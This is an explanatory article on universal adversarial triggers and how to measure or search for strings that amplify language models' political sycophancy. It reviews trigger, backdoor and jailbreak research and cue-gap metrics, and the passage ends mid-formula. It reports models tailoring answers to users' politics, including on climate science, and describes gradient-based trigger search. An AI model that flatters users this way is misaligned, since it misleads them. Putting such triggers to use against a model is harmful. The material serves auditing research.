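# Universal adversarial triggers that amplify political bias in language models

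## What universal triggers and political cues are

A universal adversarial trigger is a short string of tokens that changes how a language model behaves when it is added to almost any prompt. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. Researchers find triggers by automated search, and many look like nonsense. A political cue is ordinary wording in a prompt that signals a party, ideology or political identity, such as a user's remark that they vote Republican. Language models often answer the same policy question differently when the prompt contains such a cue.

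Together, these two facts suggest that a trigger could make a model react more strongly to a political cue than it otherwise would. An auditor checking whether a chatbot treats users of different parties alike might search for such a trigger to test how steady its answers are, and a propagandist might search for one too. No study published by December 2026 appears to have run exactly this search on a current chat model, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments.

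### Tokens, probabilities and gradients

Before a model processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token need not be a whole word. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an example in which two words and a colon become four tokens because one of the words is split in two. The models in that paper have vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. Even the smallest vocabulary allows about 119 trillion different three-token strings, so nobody looks for triggers by trying them all.

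Each token has an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it in the model. The model passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic, which are called weights. The model then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. An answer to a question about taxes takes a few hundred such picks, and any effect a trigger has on the answer comes from changing the probabilities behind them.

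Both training and trigger search usually rely on the gradient of a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model's output gets closer to some target. The gradient shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number used to calculate it increased slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights, while trigger search keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient at the trigger's embeddings to estimate which token swaps would lower the loss.

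### The definition

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined the universal trigger as the solution to a problem that, for a collection of $N$ inputs, looks like this:

$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(s; x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the inputs, $s$ is a candidate string, and the semicolon joins the two. $f$ is the model, $y$ is the output the searcher wants, and $L$ is the loss. The sum divided by $N$ is the average loss over the collection, and $\arg\min$ means "the string for which this average is smallest". The trigger $s^{*}$ is therefore the string that brings the model closest on average to the chosen output when placed in front of each input.

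For a text classifier, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the target class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, about 2.3 when it is 0.1, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. A string that works very well on half the inputs but fails badly on the rest therefore has a high average loss.

The averaging makes the trigger universal. Without it, the formula would describe an ordinary attack, which searches for a string that makes the model fail on one particular input. Wallace and colleagues gave two reasons why the difference matters. Anyone can copy a universal trigger and use it without access to the model's weights. And because the trigger does not depend on any one input, its success points to a general pattern in the model's behavior. Such a pattern is more useful to an auditor than a single failure, since almost any model will fail on some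 carefully altered question.

A "universal" trigger works across many prompts, but not necessarily across models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves "universal" for attacks that work across separate queries and calls attacks "transferable" if they also work on models other than the one where they were found.

The formula allows triggers to be readable text. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, added a penalty for improbable wording to the search and found readable three-word phrases that still flipped most of a sentiment model's predictions. However, the formula is written for a single desired output. A search for triggers that strengthen a model's reaction to a political cue has to compare its answers with and without the cue, so it needs a different objective.

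### The 2019 experiments

Wallace and colleagues first tested triggers on models that label film reviews as positive or negative. They excluded sentiment words so that the search couldn't simply return an insult. Adding the same three words to the start of each positive review cut the model's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. A different three-word trigger had about the same effect on negative reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and to 13% with a ten-word trigger.

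The next experiment used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single word to the front of the second sentence cut accuracy on the entailment pairs from 89.94%, the mean of three models, to 0.55%. The search for this word used only two of those models, but the third lost even more accuracy than they did.

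These words appear in the dataset's contradictions far more often than chance would predict, and the models had learned the association as a shortcut. When the researchers skipped the search and used the words most typical of contradictions, accuracy collapsed nearly as far, to between 1.45% and 3.77% for one model. The attack mostly failed in the other direction. Accuracy on true contradictions fell by only 8 to 19 points, probably because the models' shortcut for entailment is word overlap between the two sentences, and a fixed word cannot create overlap in every pair.

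SQuAD, the next target, is a reading comprehension test in which the model must pick out the words in a paragraph that answer a question. The trigger contained the answer that the researchers wanted the model to give, which for "why" questions was a violent phrase. An attack counted only if the model returned that answer exactly. On the model used in the search, attacks succeeded for 31.6% of "why" questions and for 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. The 72% reported for "why" questions in the paper's abstract comes from a second model. The researchers had removed tokens from the trigger one at a time and kept the version that worked best on that second model, so this was not a clean test on an unseen model.

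The experiment closest to a chatbot used the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text generator. The aim was to make the model write racist text whatever the user typed. A generator has no single correct output to flip, so the loss rewarded similarity to racist example texts. Thirty hand-written sentences were enough. With a six-token trigger, 98 of 100 samples were racial or offensive, and 63 contained an explicitly racist statement. The same trigger produced explicit racism 58% of the time in a version of GPT-2 about three times larger.

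One of the six tokens named a racial group, so the researchers tested whether the name alone could explain the racist output. It produced explicit racism in 2% of samples. A search for political triggers needs the same check, because a string that contains a party's name may just be a political cue.

Later work has reproduced the basic effect. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) reports that accuracy on positive reviews fell from 89.2% to 2.4% with five tokens and to 0.4% with ten. Arockiaraj and colleagues reduced accuracy from 0.91 to 0.09 with three words, but sampling words at random and keeping the most damaging ones reduced it to 0.11. Both methods selected openly negative words, which Wallace and colleagues had excluded and which can be found without gradients.

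Current models are also vulnerable. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) describes irrelevant text that, when added to any maths problem, makes a reasoning model more than 300% more likely to give a wrong answer. However, a shift in political sensitivity is harder to define than a wrong answer, and none of these experiments compared users of different parties.

### Backdoors, personas and jailbreaks

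A backdoor also involves a phrase that switches on a behaviour, and the literature calls that phrase a trigger too. But an attacker creates a backdoor by tampering with the model's training, whereas someone searching for a universal trigger leaves the model unchanged. In Khilar's example, a small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. An attacker then puts a fixed phrase in front of some of the training questions and changes the target answers to agree with the user. The resulting model agrees with the user on nearly every question that carries the phrase, but without it still gets about 88% right, as a clean model does. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the two by intent, since an adversary injects a backdoor deliberately, while most strings found by search exploit accidents of training.

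In practice the boundary is not always clear. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), which summarises a multi-year US intelligence research programme, describes "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from untampered data and that an attacker can exploit much like planted ones. The SNLI words fit that description. An auditor who finds a string that makes a model more partisan therefore cannot conclude from the string alone that someone planted it.

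A persona instruction assigns the model an identity, for example "You are a committed conservative," whereas a political cue tells the model about the user. A persona works through its plain meaning and needs no search. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested personas and cues together. The study gave five models a persona in the system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the conversation, and varied the information they received about the user. The personas substantially moved the models' starting positions but had limited effect on how far a user's identity or opinion then shifted the answers. A persona therefore mostly causes a stance shift, in which answers with and without a cue move together. A trigger that only caused a stance shift would change the model's political positions without making its answers more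 responsive to the user's politics.

Some suffixes get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, a form of jailbreaking. These are the best-known strings found by search, and much of the recent literature uses "adversarial trigger" to refer to them. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that these suffixes transferred inconsistently across 13 open models, so a string that works on many prompts may still fail on another model.

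A suffix that only stops refusals would have little effect on a question about tax rates, which models usually answer. It could matter more on abortion. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed assistants and randomly varied the user's politics. On abortion, Google's Gemma declined to take a position with every user, while Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost nobody else. Stopping these refusals could change the difference between users' answers, and a careless auditor might mistake this for a change in political sensitivity.

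### Political cues

The cleanest way to see the effect of a cue is a matched pair of prompts that differ in nothing else:

- Should the federal government raise income taxes on people who earn more than $400,000 a year?
- As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question. Should the federal government raise income taxes on people who earn more than $400,000 a year?

The added sentence contains no argument or opinion about taxes. If the answer moves to the right, the model has predicted a conservative Republican's view of taxes and shifted its answer towards that view.

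The wording of that sentence comes from *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), which put it before survey questions for six leading models. On 500 questions that sharply divide Democrats and Republicans, the models' answers without a cue were closer to those of Democratic respondents 70% to 77% of the time. The Republican cue lowered that share to between 14% and 43%, while the matching cue for a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%. A sentence in which the user claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI changed each model's share by five points at most, so the models were reacting to the party and ideology in the cues rather than to an introduction as such.

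Cues can be shorter or less direct. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) used statements such as "I am a Republican" and found GPT-4o highly sensitive to them. Timoneda's scripted users revealed their politics in passing during small talk, before asking anything political. Fu and colleagues separated a label for the user's identity from a stated opinion on the issue and found that a model's susceptibility to one does not predict its susceptibility to the other, which is a reason to use one kind of cue throughout.

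This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what a user believes or seems to believe. Timoneda traces it to the stage of training in which human raters rank a model's answers. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and the model learns to give them.

### The two open questions

Searched tokens might make a model react more strongly to a political cue. This would widen the cue gap, which is the difference in political position between the cued and the uncued answer. There is some reason to think that models have a weakness such tokens could exploit. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) identifies a single direction in the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, that separates Republican from Democratic text. Pushing the activity along that direction changes the model's output in predictable ways. However, the experimenters changed the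 activity directly, whereas a trigger can affect it only through the prompt.

Developers often describe their systems as neutral or balanced, as Timoneda notes. The 2019 results suggest caution about using triggers to test that claim, even if some string reliably made a model more partisan towards partisan users. The SNLI words exposed a shortcut that the models also used on ordinary inputs. The GPT-2 string, however, was nonsense that no user would ever type, and Wallace and colleagues offered no comparable explanation of why it worked.

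## Measuring the gap between cued and uncued answers

To show that a trigger makes a model more responsive to a user's politics, an auditor needs to measure how responsive the model already is. Most political audits instead give a model a fixed questionnaire, score the answers and report a single position, usually somewhat left of centre. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, object that calling such a position "biased" assumes a neutral point, which nobody has defined. They also argue that a model gives a different pattern of answers for each role and set of instructions, rather than having a single underlying ideology.

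The cue gap needs no neutral point, because it compares a model only with itself.

### Matched prompts

For each policy question, an auditor writes a matched pair of prompts like the two about income tax above. Everything except the cue stays the same, including the order of the answer options, the length instructions and the position of any trigger.

If a cued prompt differs from the uncued one in phrasing as well as in the cue, the auditor cannot tell which difference changed the answer, because models react to small changes in phrasing. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models the test's 62 statements with ten wordings of the instructions. The wording strongly affected the models' economic scores, while the settings that control how randomly a model picks tokens had almost no effect. Repeating the cued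 and uncued comparison under several phrasings guards against a result that depends on one of them.

The cue's position could matter too. Fu and colleagues put the user's identity in the system prompt and the user's opinion in the message. When they swapped the positions on two models, both cues still had an effect. Each prompt also needs a fresh conversation, since a chatbot that remembers earlier chats could carry a cue into the uncued answer.

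Models can make assumptions about a questioner's politics even when the prompt is "uncued", meaning that it states none. Törnberg and Schimmel asked their six models which option the questioner wanted to hear. With no cue, the models named the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time, compared with 87% when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat and 19% when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models mostly named a researcher or pollster and pointed to the multiple-choice format.

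### The formulas and a worked example

Let $s$ be the stance score of an answer, from -1 (left) to +1 (right). For a question $x$, a trigger $t$ and a cue $c$, the cue gap is

$$g(t) = s(t,c,x) - s(t,x).$$

The trigger is in both prompts and the cue is in only one. Averaging over $N$ questions gives

$$G(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(t,c,x_i) - s(t,x_i)\big],$$

and amplification is the average gap with the trigger minus the average gap without it:

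$$A(t) = G(t) - G(\varnothing).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for "no trigger". The table shows invented scores for one question with a Republican cue.

| | Uncued score | Cued score | Cue gap | Amplification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trigger | -0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |
| Trigger A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Trigger B | -0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Trigger A moves both the cued and uncued answers to the right by 0.30. This is a stance shift, and the model responds to the cue exactly as much as before. Trigger B moves the cued answer to the right by 0.38 but barely changes the uncued answer. An auditor who looked only at the cued answers would see similar increases and might conclude that the triggers do much the same thing.

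The formula does not show which answer moved. A trigger that left the cued score at 0.10 and pushed the uncued score down to -0.50 would also have an amplification of 0.40, although Republican users would notice no change. An audit should therefore also report the four underlying scores.

Each of the four scores also adds noise to the amplification. If the scores vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.10, the amplification on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.20, which is half the effect of trigger B. Averaging over 100 questions reduces the standard deviation to 0.02.

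### Signed, absolute and left-versus-right gaps

In the formula above, a positive gap means that the cue moved the answer to the right, and a negative gap means that it moved the answer to the left. If an audit uses both Republican and Democratic cues, a model that follows every user will have positive gaps for Republican cues and negative gaps for Democratic ones, and the average may be close to zero. The simplest remedy is to reverse the sign for Democratic cues, so that a positive gap always means the answer moved towards the user's politics.

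Keeping the gap's sign matters because some models move away from the user's opinion, which an absolute measure would count as accommodation. When users stated a left- or right-wing opinion, most of the 13 models that Fu and colleagues tested shifted towards it, but Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leaned left in response to right-wing opinions and right in response to left-wing ones.

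A left-versus-right gap compares two cued answers and leaves out the uncued one:

$$D(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s(t,c_R,x_i) - s(t,c_L,x_i)\big]$$

Here $c_R$ is a right-wing cue and $c_L$ is the matching left-wing one. This version does not depend on what the model assumes about an anonymous questioner, and it works even when the model refuses to answer without a cue. But it cannot show whether a model adapts equally to both sides. A trigger that affects only the answers given to Republicans could produce the same number as one that affects the answers given to everybody.

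The absolute version averages $|g|$, the size of each gap regardless of direction. It looks attractive because gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel out. But noise cannot cancel out either. Suppose that a cue has no effect and that $g$ varies around zero in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_g$. The expected result is then

$$E|g| = \sigma_g\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma_g.$$

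If the true gap is zero and each of the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.10, $\sigma_g$ is about 0.14 and the average absolute gap is about 0.11. Adding more questions does not reduce this error, because the average still converges to about 0.11. Sampling several answers to each prompt and averaging their scores before taking the absolute value does reduce it.

This flaw is especially serious for trigger research because a string of nonsense may make a model's answers more erratic without making them more biased. If it doubled the standard deviation of each score to 0.20, the average absolute gap would rise from 0.11 to 0.23, and the auditor would wrongly report that the trigger had amplified bias.

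*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* used an unsigned measure of this sort. The researchers wrote 573 questions about the election and asked each in 22 forms, some of which began with a statement about the user's party, ethnicity or gender. They put the resulting 12,606 prompts to 12 models, most of them daily, from July to November 2024. They used software to turn each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine distance between answers. This distance is 0 when two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated.

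Answers to the same question under different identity statements were about 0.08 apart on average. This figure covers ethnicity and gender as well as party, and part of it is noise, because the models' answers fluctuated from day to day even with randomness switched off. The researchers used questions about election procedure as a baseline, since the facts there do not depend on who is asking. Most models' answers varied noticeably more on questions about the candidates or the significance of the election.

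The cosine distances do not show which way an answer moved, or whether the difference was political. When asked about healthcare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet began its answer to a self-described Republican with Republican priorities, such as less government involvement, and its answer to a Democrat with the Democrats' case for wider access. The researchers judged that the answers had similar content and differed mainly in order, emphasis and wording. Measuring how far to the right such an answer lies would require a stance score.

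### An early version of the measure

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, had already compared GPT-2's output under different cues. They had the model complete sentences such as "I am from [state]. I think", and a classifier scored each continuation from 0 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). Their "indirect bias" is the distance between two distributions of these scores:

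$$B_{\text{indirect}}(o) = \Delta(X_o, X_{\text{all}})$$

$X_o$ is the text generated for one group of keywords, such as the Republican-leaning states, and $X_{\text{all}}$ is the text for all groups together. Indirect bias is close to an absolute cue gap, with the state as the cue and the overall mixture in place of the uncued answer. Among policy topics, indirect bias was 4.27 for immigration and 0.66 for healthcare. The researchers acknowledged that the measure does not indicate the direction of the bias.

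For "direct bias", the prompts named a party or candidate, as in "I am a democrat. Talking about [topic] issue I". The researchers calculated the indirect bias separately for liberal ($L$) and conservative ($C$) prompts and took the difference:

$$B_{\text{direct}}(o) = \big|B^{L}_{\text{indirect}}(o) - B^{C}_{\text{indirect}}(o)\big|$$

Despite its name, direct bias is based on how much topics stand out within the liberal prompts and within the conservative prompts, not on the gap between the two sets. If a model wrote equally liberal text after every liberal prompt and equally conservative text after every conservative one, whatever the topic, both terms would be zero, and so would the direct bias. The left-versus-right gap would still be very large. Liu and colleagues wanted a measure that is low when a model follows both sides equally well, but detecting amplification requires one that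 rises when the model follows them further.

### Turning answers into scores

The formulas require a stance score as input. Auditors get this score in one of three ways, and a trigger could distort each of them.

The cheapest is to have the model agree or disagree with a statement and read off the probabilities of the two words:

$$s = d\,\frac{p_{\text{agree}} - p_{\text{disagree}}}{p_{\text{agree}} + p_{\text{disagree}}}$$

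Here $d$ is +1 if agreement is the right-wing answer and -1 if it is the left-wing one. For a right-wing statement, a probability of 0.55 for agreement and 0.45 for disagreement gives a score of 0.10. Because nothing is sampled, repeating the calculation adds no noise.

The method reveals little about what the model would write when answering freely. Kamal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' answers flipped when researchers forced them into a multiple-choice format. The fraction can also mislead when both words are unlikely. If "agree" has a probability of 0.02 and "disagree" 0.01, the score is 0.33, although the model would produce neither word 97% of the time.

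A tendency to agree with everything causes another problem. Törnberg and Schimmel classified the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test and found that agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 of them and the left-wing answer to only 20. A model that agreed equally with every statement would score about +0.26 on a scale from -1 to +1. A trigger that only made a model agree more often would therefore appear to move it to the right, and if it did so mainly when a cue was present, it would look like amplification. Using equal numbers of left- and right-wing statements removes most of this distortion.

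Scoring with a classifier lets the language model write freely. Liu and colleagues trained their classifier on news articles from ten outlets, including CNN, Fox News and Breitbart, and labelled each article by its outlet. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.984 out of a maximum of 1. This shows that the classifier could tell liberal outlets from conservative ones, though it may have relied partly on house style. It doesn't show how well the classifier works on a different kind of text, such as a chatbot's answer about tax rates.

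In the same study, the researchers optimised GPT-2's text against a score of this kind, using a second classifier trained on the same news articles to steer it towards neutral wording. The average indirect bias fell from 1.31 to 0.34, but the 170 people who read samples saw a much smaller improvement, about half a point on a seven-point scale. They rated the output of a cruder method based on word lists as the least biased. A trigger search also optimises against its scorer, so an auditor should check the result with a different scorer.

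The recent studies mostly use another language model to rate each answer on a scale. This model can process an argument and identify which side an answer takes, but it may be politically biased itself. Timoneda used two rating models from different developers. Their stance scores correlated at 0.92 with each other and at 0.74 with a human coder on 700 classifications, so agreement between models does not prove that their ratings are correct.

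Judges are less reliable at scoring the gap between cued and uncued answers than at scoring the political position of a single answer. When the three judges used by Fu and colleagues ranked the uncued answers, the correlation between every pair of judges was at least 0.91. The lowest correlation fell to 0.62 for the change caused by an identity cue, and to 0.38 when the user stated both an identity and an opinion. Subtracting one score from another removes much of what the judges agree on and keeps their individual errors. Measuring amplification requires a further subtraction, so high agreement on single answers is not enough to validate the measurement. The judge's input should exclude both the cue and the trigger, since either could influence its score.

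Refusals need separate treatment under any method. When Timoneda asked about abortion without giving any information about the user, four of the six systems refused every time, so they have no uncued score. Treating refusals as centrist answers can hide real changes. Scored this way, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 had similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72 on a ten-point scale, although the newer version had stopped accommodating liberal users and still accommodated conservatives. It is safer to report how often the model refuses under each cue, and to calculate amplification only from questions it answers in all four conditions.

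### How large the gaps are without a trigger

The most detailed figures for party labels come from Törnberg and Schimmel, who collected 30,990 responses in April 2026. They first asked their six models, without a cue, 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys and two political questionnaires. They then repeated both questionnaires and the 500 most divisive survey questions without a cue, with the two party cues, with the university researcher's introduction, and with introductions from researchers at a progressive and a conservative think tank.

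On the Political Compass Test, the Republican cue moved GPT-5 from -1.07 to +0.47 on a scale from -2 to +2, which is a cue gap of 0.77 on the scale used here. The gap was about 1.00 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.31 for GPT-4o. A general tendency to agree could explain part of GPT-4o's gap, but it is too weak to explain the other two.

For the survey questions, the researchers measured how far each model's answers were from those of Democratic and Republican respondents. They used the Wasserstein distance, scaled from 0 to 1, which reflects how much of one set of answers would have to move, and how far along the ordered options, to match the other. The Republican cue brought the models 0.081 closer to Republican respondents on average, while the Democratic cue brought them 0.010 closer to Democratic ones. The rightward shift was 8.0 times as large as the leftward shift.

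The direction of this asymmetry is more reliable than the ratio. All six models moved further to the right than to the left, but the leftward shift is so small that slight noise changes the ratio greatly. When the researchers ran the questions three more times, the average effect of the Democratic cue over all four runs was indistinguishable from zero, so a ratio based on those runs would be meaningless. The difference between the effects of the two cues, however, barely changed.

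The models also had little room to move left, because their uncued answers already resembled those of Democrats. A search for a trigger that strengthens the response to Democratic users would face the same limit. An auditor should therefore measure amplification separately for each party and report how much further the answers could move on the scale.

The choice of uncued prompt matters more when the gap is small. On the 30 most divisive questions, the researchers tried three introductions with no stated politics: a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American". The last two moved answers away from those of Democrats by 0.03 to 0.04. That is negligible beside the 0.47 caused by the Republican cue, but it is about half the 0.07 by which the Democratic cue moved answers toward those of Democrats.

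Fu and colleagues found even larger differences between models. They described the user as a member of one of Pew's nine political groups and asked for a short commentary on a news item containing evidence for both sides. On a scale from -1 to +1, the left-versus-right gap was 1.58 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.40 for Mistral Small 3.2. Since the largest possible gap is 2, a trigger could widen Kimi's by at most 0.42.

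Stronger cues sometimes had weaker effects. Six of the 13 models moved less for "Faith and Flag Conservatives", the group furthest to the right, than for "Committed Conservatives". These models tended to write about the most conservative group from the outside instead of adopting its perspective. A stated identity and a stated opinion together also moved every model less than the sum of their separate effects. A trigger that acts like a second, more emphatic cue might therefore produce little amplification, or even narrow the gap.

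In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, the gap was less lopsided. GPT-5.5's average score, converted to the same scale, was about -0.36 with no information about the user, -0.68 with strongly liberal users and +0.04 with strongly conservative ones, so the gaps were about 0.32 to the left and 0.39 to the right. The cue here was the user's stated opinions about abortion rather than a party label. The size of a gap depends on the cue, the topic and the scoring method, so amplification figures are comparable only when all three are the same.

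### When a gap counts as bias

A large gap between cued and uncued answers can be appropriate when users make their politics part of the task, such as by asking which candidate best fits their views or for help with a speech to a Republican club. An assistant that ignored this information would be less useful without being fairer.

A model could reasonably interpret Törnberg and Schimmel's cue, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as a request for a conservative view. They accept that this probably explains some of the effect, but give two reasons why it cannot explain all of it. First, the models predicted that the questioner wanted a Democratic answer even when the prompt contained no cue that could serve as an instruction. Second, the models that leaned furthest left without a cue moved furthest right with the Republican one, with a correlation of 0.80. A model with firm left-wing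 commitments should have moved less.

The correlation is weak evidence, because the models that started furthest left would also have moved the furthest if all six had simply obeyed the supposed instruction and given identical conservative answers. The expectations that the models report about the questioner are more informative, but they don't show why the answers changed.

The other studies do not settle the question. Fu and colleagues told the models that they were writing an analysis for the user described in the prompt, which encourages them to tailor their answers. Timoneda's users asked plainly whether abortion should be legal, but only after giving their own opinions on it. A cleaner test would mention the user's party in passing, ask a question that does not call for a tailored answer, and use a signed stance score.

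Whether a gap counts as bias depends first on the task. On questions with a settled factual answer, a gap in substance is an error. In Timoneda's audit, Grok 4.3's answers on climate change scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when it had no information about the user, but 6.78 with strongly sceptical users. Four of the other five systems gave sceptics and believers nearly the same answer. All six systems also shifted towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, which seems harmless.

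Contested policy questions fall in between. If the user asks for a neutral overview or for the model's own assessment, the substance of the answer should not change with the user's party, though the choice of examples and of which terms to explain may.

Bare party labels are also better cues for an audit than arguments or opinions. When a user presents an argument, a changed answer may be a sensible response to it, but a label gives the model no such reason to change. Opinions may still be more common than labels in real conversations.

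The judges used by Fu and colleagues flagged 9% of uncued answers for leaving out one side's facts or arguments, compared with 20% of answers cued with the user's political identity. Users who receive such an answer didn't ask for a partial account and can't easily tell that they got one. As Timoneda points out, such differences appear only when someone compares conversations, and each user sees only their own.

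The objection is weaker against amplification than against the gap itself. A meaningless string of tokens contains no information about what the user wants, so if the original amount of tailoring was appropriate, the string gives the model no reason to do more of it. This argument fails if the trigger can be read as an instruction, such as a request for an answer suited to the reader. In that case, a wider gap may only show that the model followed the instruction.

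## Turning the gap into an objective and searching for tokens

A model's average cue gap without a trigger is fixed, so the trigger with the highest amplification is the one with the largest average gap, $G(t)$. An auditor could look for it by trying random strings and keeping the best. Most search methods are more efficient because they use gradients to predict which tokens are worth trying, which requires a differentiable stance score.

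### Why a free-text score has no usable gradient

Suppose a model always picks the most probable next token. A slight change to the trigger's embeddings changes the probabilities slightly, but it usually leaves every pick the same. The answer and its stance score then stay the same too, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show which direction would move the answer politically to the right. A large enough change alters one pick, which changes the rest of the answer and makes the score jump.

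Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* when they searched for pairs of prompts and outputs, such as a harmless prompt that leads GPT-2 to insult a celebrity. The model had to write the output, but a yes-or-no requirement has no gradient, so they maximised the log-probability of the output given the prompt, which changes smoothly. If that probability is above 0.5, a model that always picks the most probable token will write the output. In practice, the models often wrote it at much lower probabilities.

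### Substitutes for the stance score

The simplest substitute for a free-text score is the log-odds of "agree" over "disagree":

$$\ell = d\,\log\frac{p_{\text{agree}}}{p_{\text{disagree}}}$$

As before, $d$ is +1 if agreement is the right-wing answer and -1 if it is the left-wing one. The previous section's score, which is based on these two probabilities, is a squashed version of the log-odds, $s = \tanh(\ell/2)$. Its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain. At $s = 0.9$ the gradient is about a fifth of its value at $s = 0$, so a search using this score makes slow progress on questions where the model already has a firm answer.

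Log-odds have the opposite weakness. Raising the probability of agreement from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds as much to $\ell$ as raising it from 0.5 to 0.99, but only the second change would matter to a user. An auditor can search with log-odds and then use $s$ to choose among the triggers found.

A model may also write "agree", "Agree" or "AGREE", which are different tokens. Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, combined the probabilities of several spellings of each answer, so that a suffix would not appear to work just because it changed the capitalisation. They also corrected for the model's preference for certain answers when it sees no question. This correction matters less for the cue gap, because the preference affects the cued and uncued log-odds similarly and largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

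Like the score in the previous section, log-odds can mislead when both words are unlikely, as when a trigger makes the model refuse the cued question or write broken text. An auditor can avoid this by rejecting any trigger that leaves the two words with less than, say, half of the total probability after either prompt. Models that reason before answering are also harder to score, because the probabilities right after the prompt are not those of the final answer. The auditor has to turn the reasoning off or supply fixed reasoning text, and either choice changes the system under test.

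A different substitute uses fixed reference answers. The auditor writes a right-wing answer $r_R$ and a left-wing answer $r_L$ to each question and compares their log-probabilities per token:

$$\ell_{\text{ref}} = \frac{\log p(r_R)}{|r_R|} - \frac{\log p(r_L)}{|r_L|}$$

Here $|r|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and both probabilities depend on the prompt. This works with ordinary prose, but most tokens in an answer have little to do with its politics. If the right-wing reference is blunt and the left-wing one is heavily qualified, a trigger that makes the model blunter with Republican users will seem to widen the gap. References that match in length and style and differ only in position reduce this problem.

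A high probability for a reference answer also doesn't guarantee that the model will write anything like it. Many attacks raise the probability of a fixed opening, but Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that the rest of the answer often doesn't match.

An auditor could instead ignore stance and maximise the difference between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the cue. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

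$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the cued and uncued probabilities, $m$ is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 when they share no tokens.

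Guo, Yang and Abbasi (2022) used a closely related objective in *Auto-Debias*. They searched for short strings of words that made a language model treat men and women as differently as possible. Their models fill in a blank, so each test consisted of a word such as "he" or "she", the candidate string and a blank. They calculated the divergence between the predictions for the male and female words over a list of stereotyped words, including job titles, and kept the strings with the highest divergence. They then trained the model to reduce the divergence on those strings. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, for example in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026).

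This has the same structure as a search for political triggers, with the same string in both prompts and only the identity changed. But divergence doesn't show which way the answers shifted, and it can be badly misleading when computed over the full vocabulary. Suppose the probabilities of "agree" and "disagree" are 0.55 and 0.45 with a Republican cue, and the reverse without it. For a right-wing statement, the cue gap is 0.20, but the divergence is only 0.005. If the model merely begins the cued answer with "I" and the uncued one with "The", the divergence is 0.69. A change of style or a refusal in one prompt could therefore count for over 100 times as much as a real political shift.

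Guo and colleagues avoided most of this by limiting the comparison to relevant words. But if the only relevant words are "agree" and "disagree", log-odds are better because they keep the direction of the difference.

It is also possible to optimise a free-text score directly, using the identity

$$\nabla\, E[s(y)] = E\big[s(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)\big]$$

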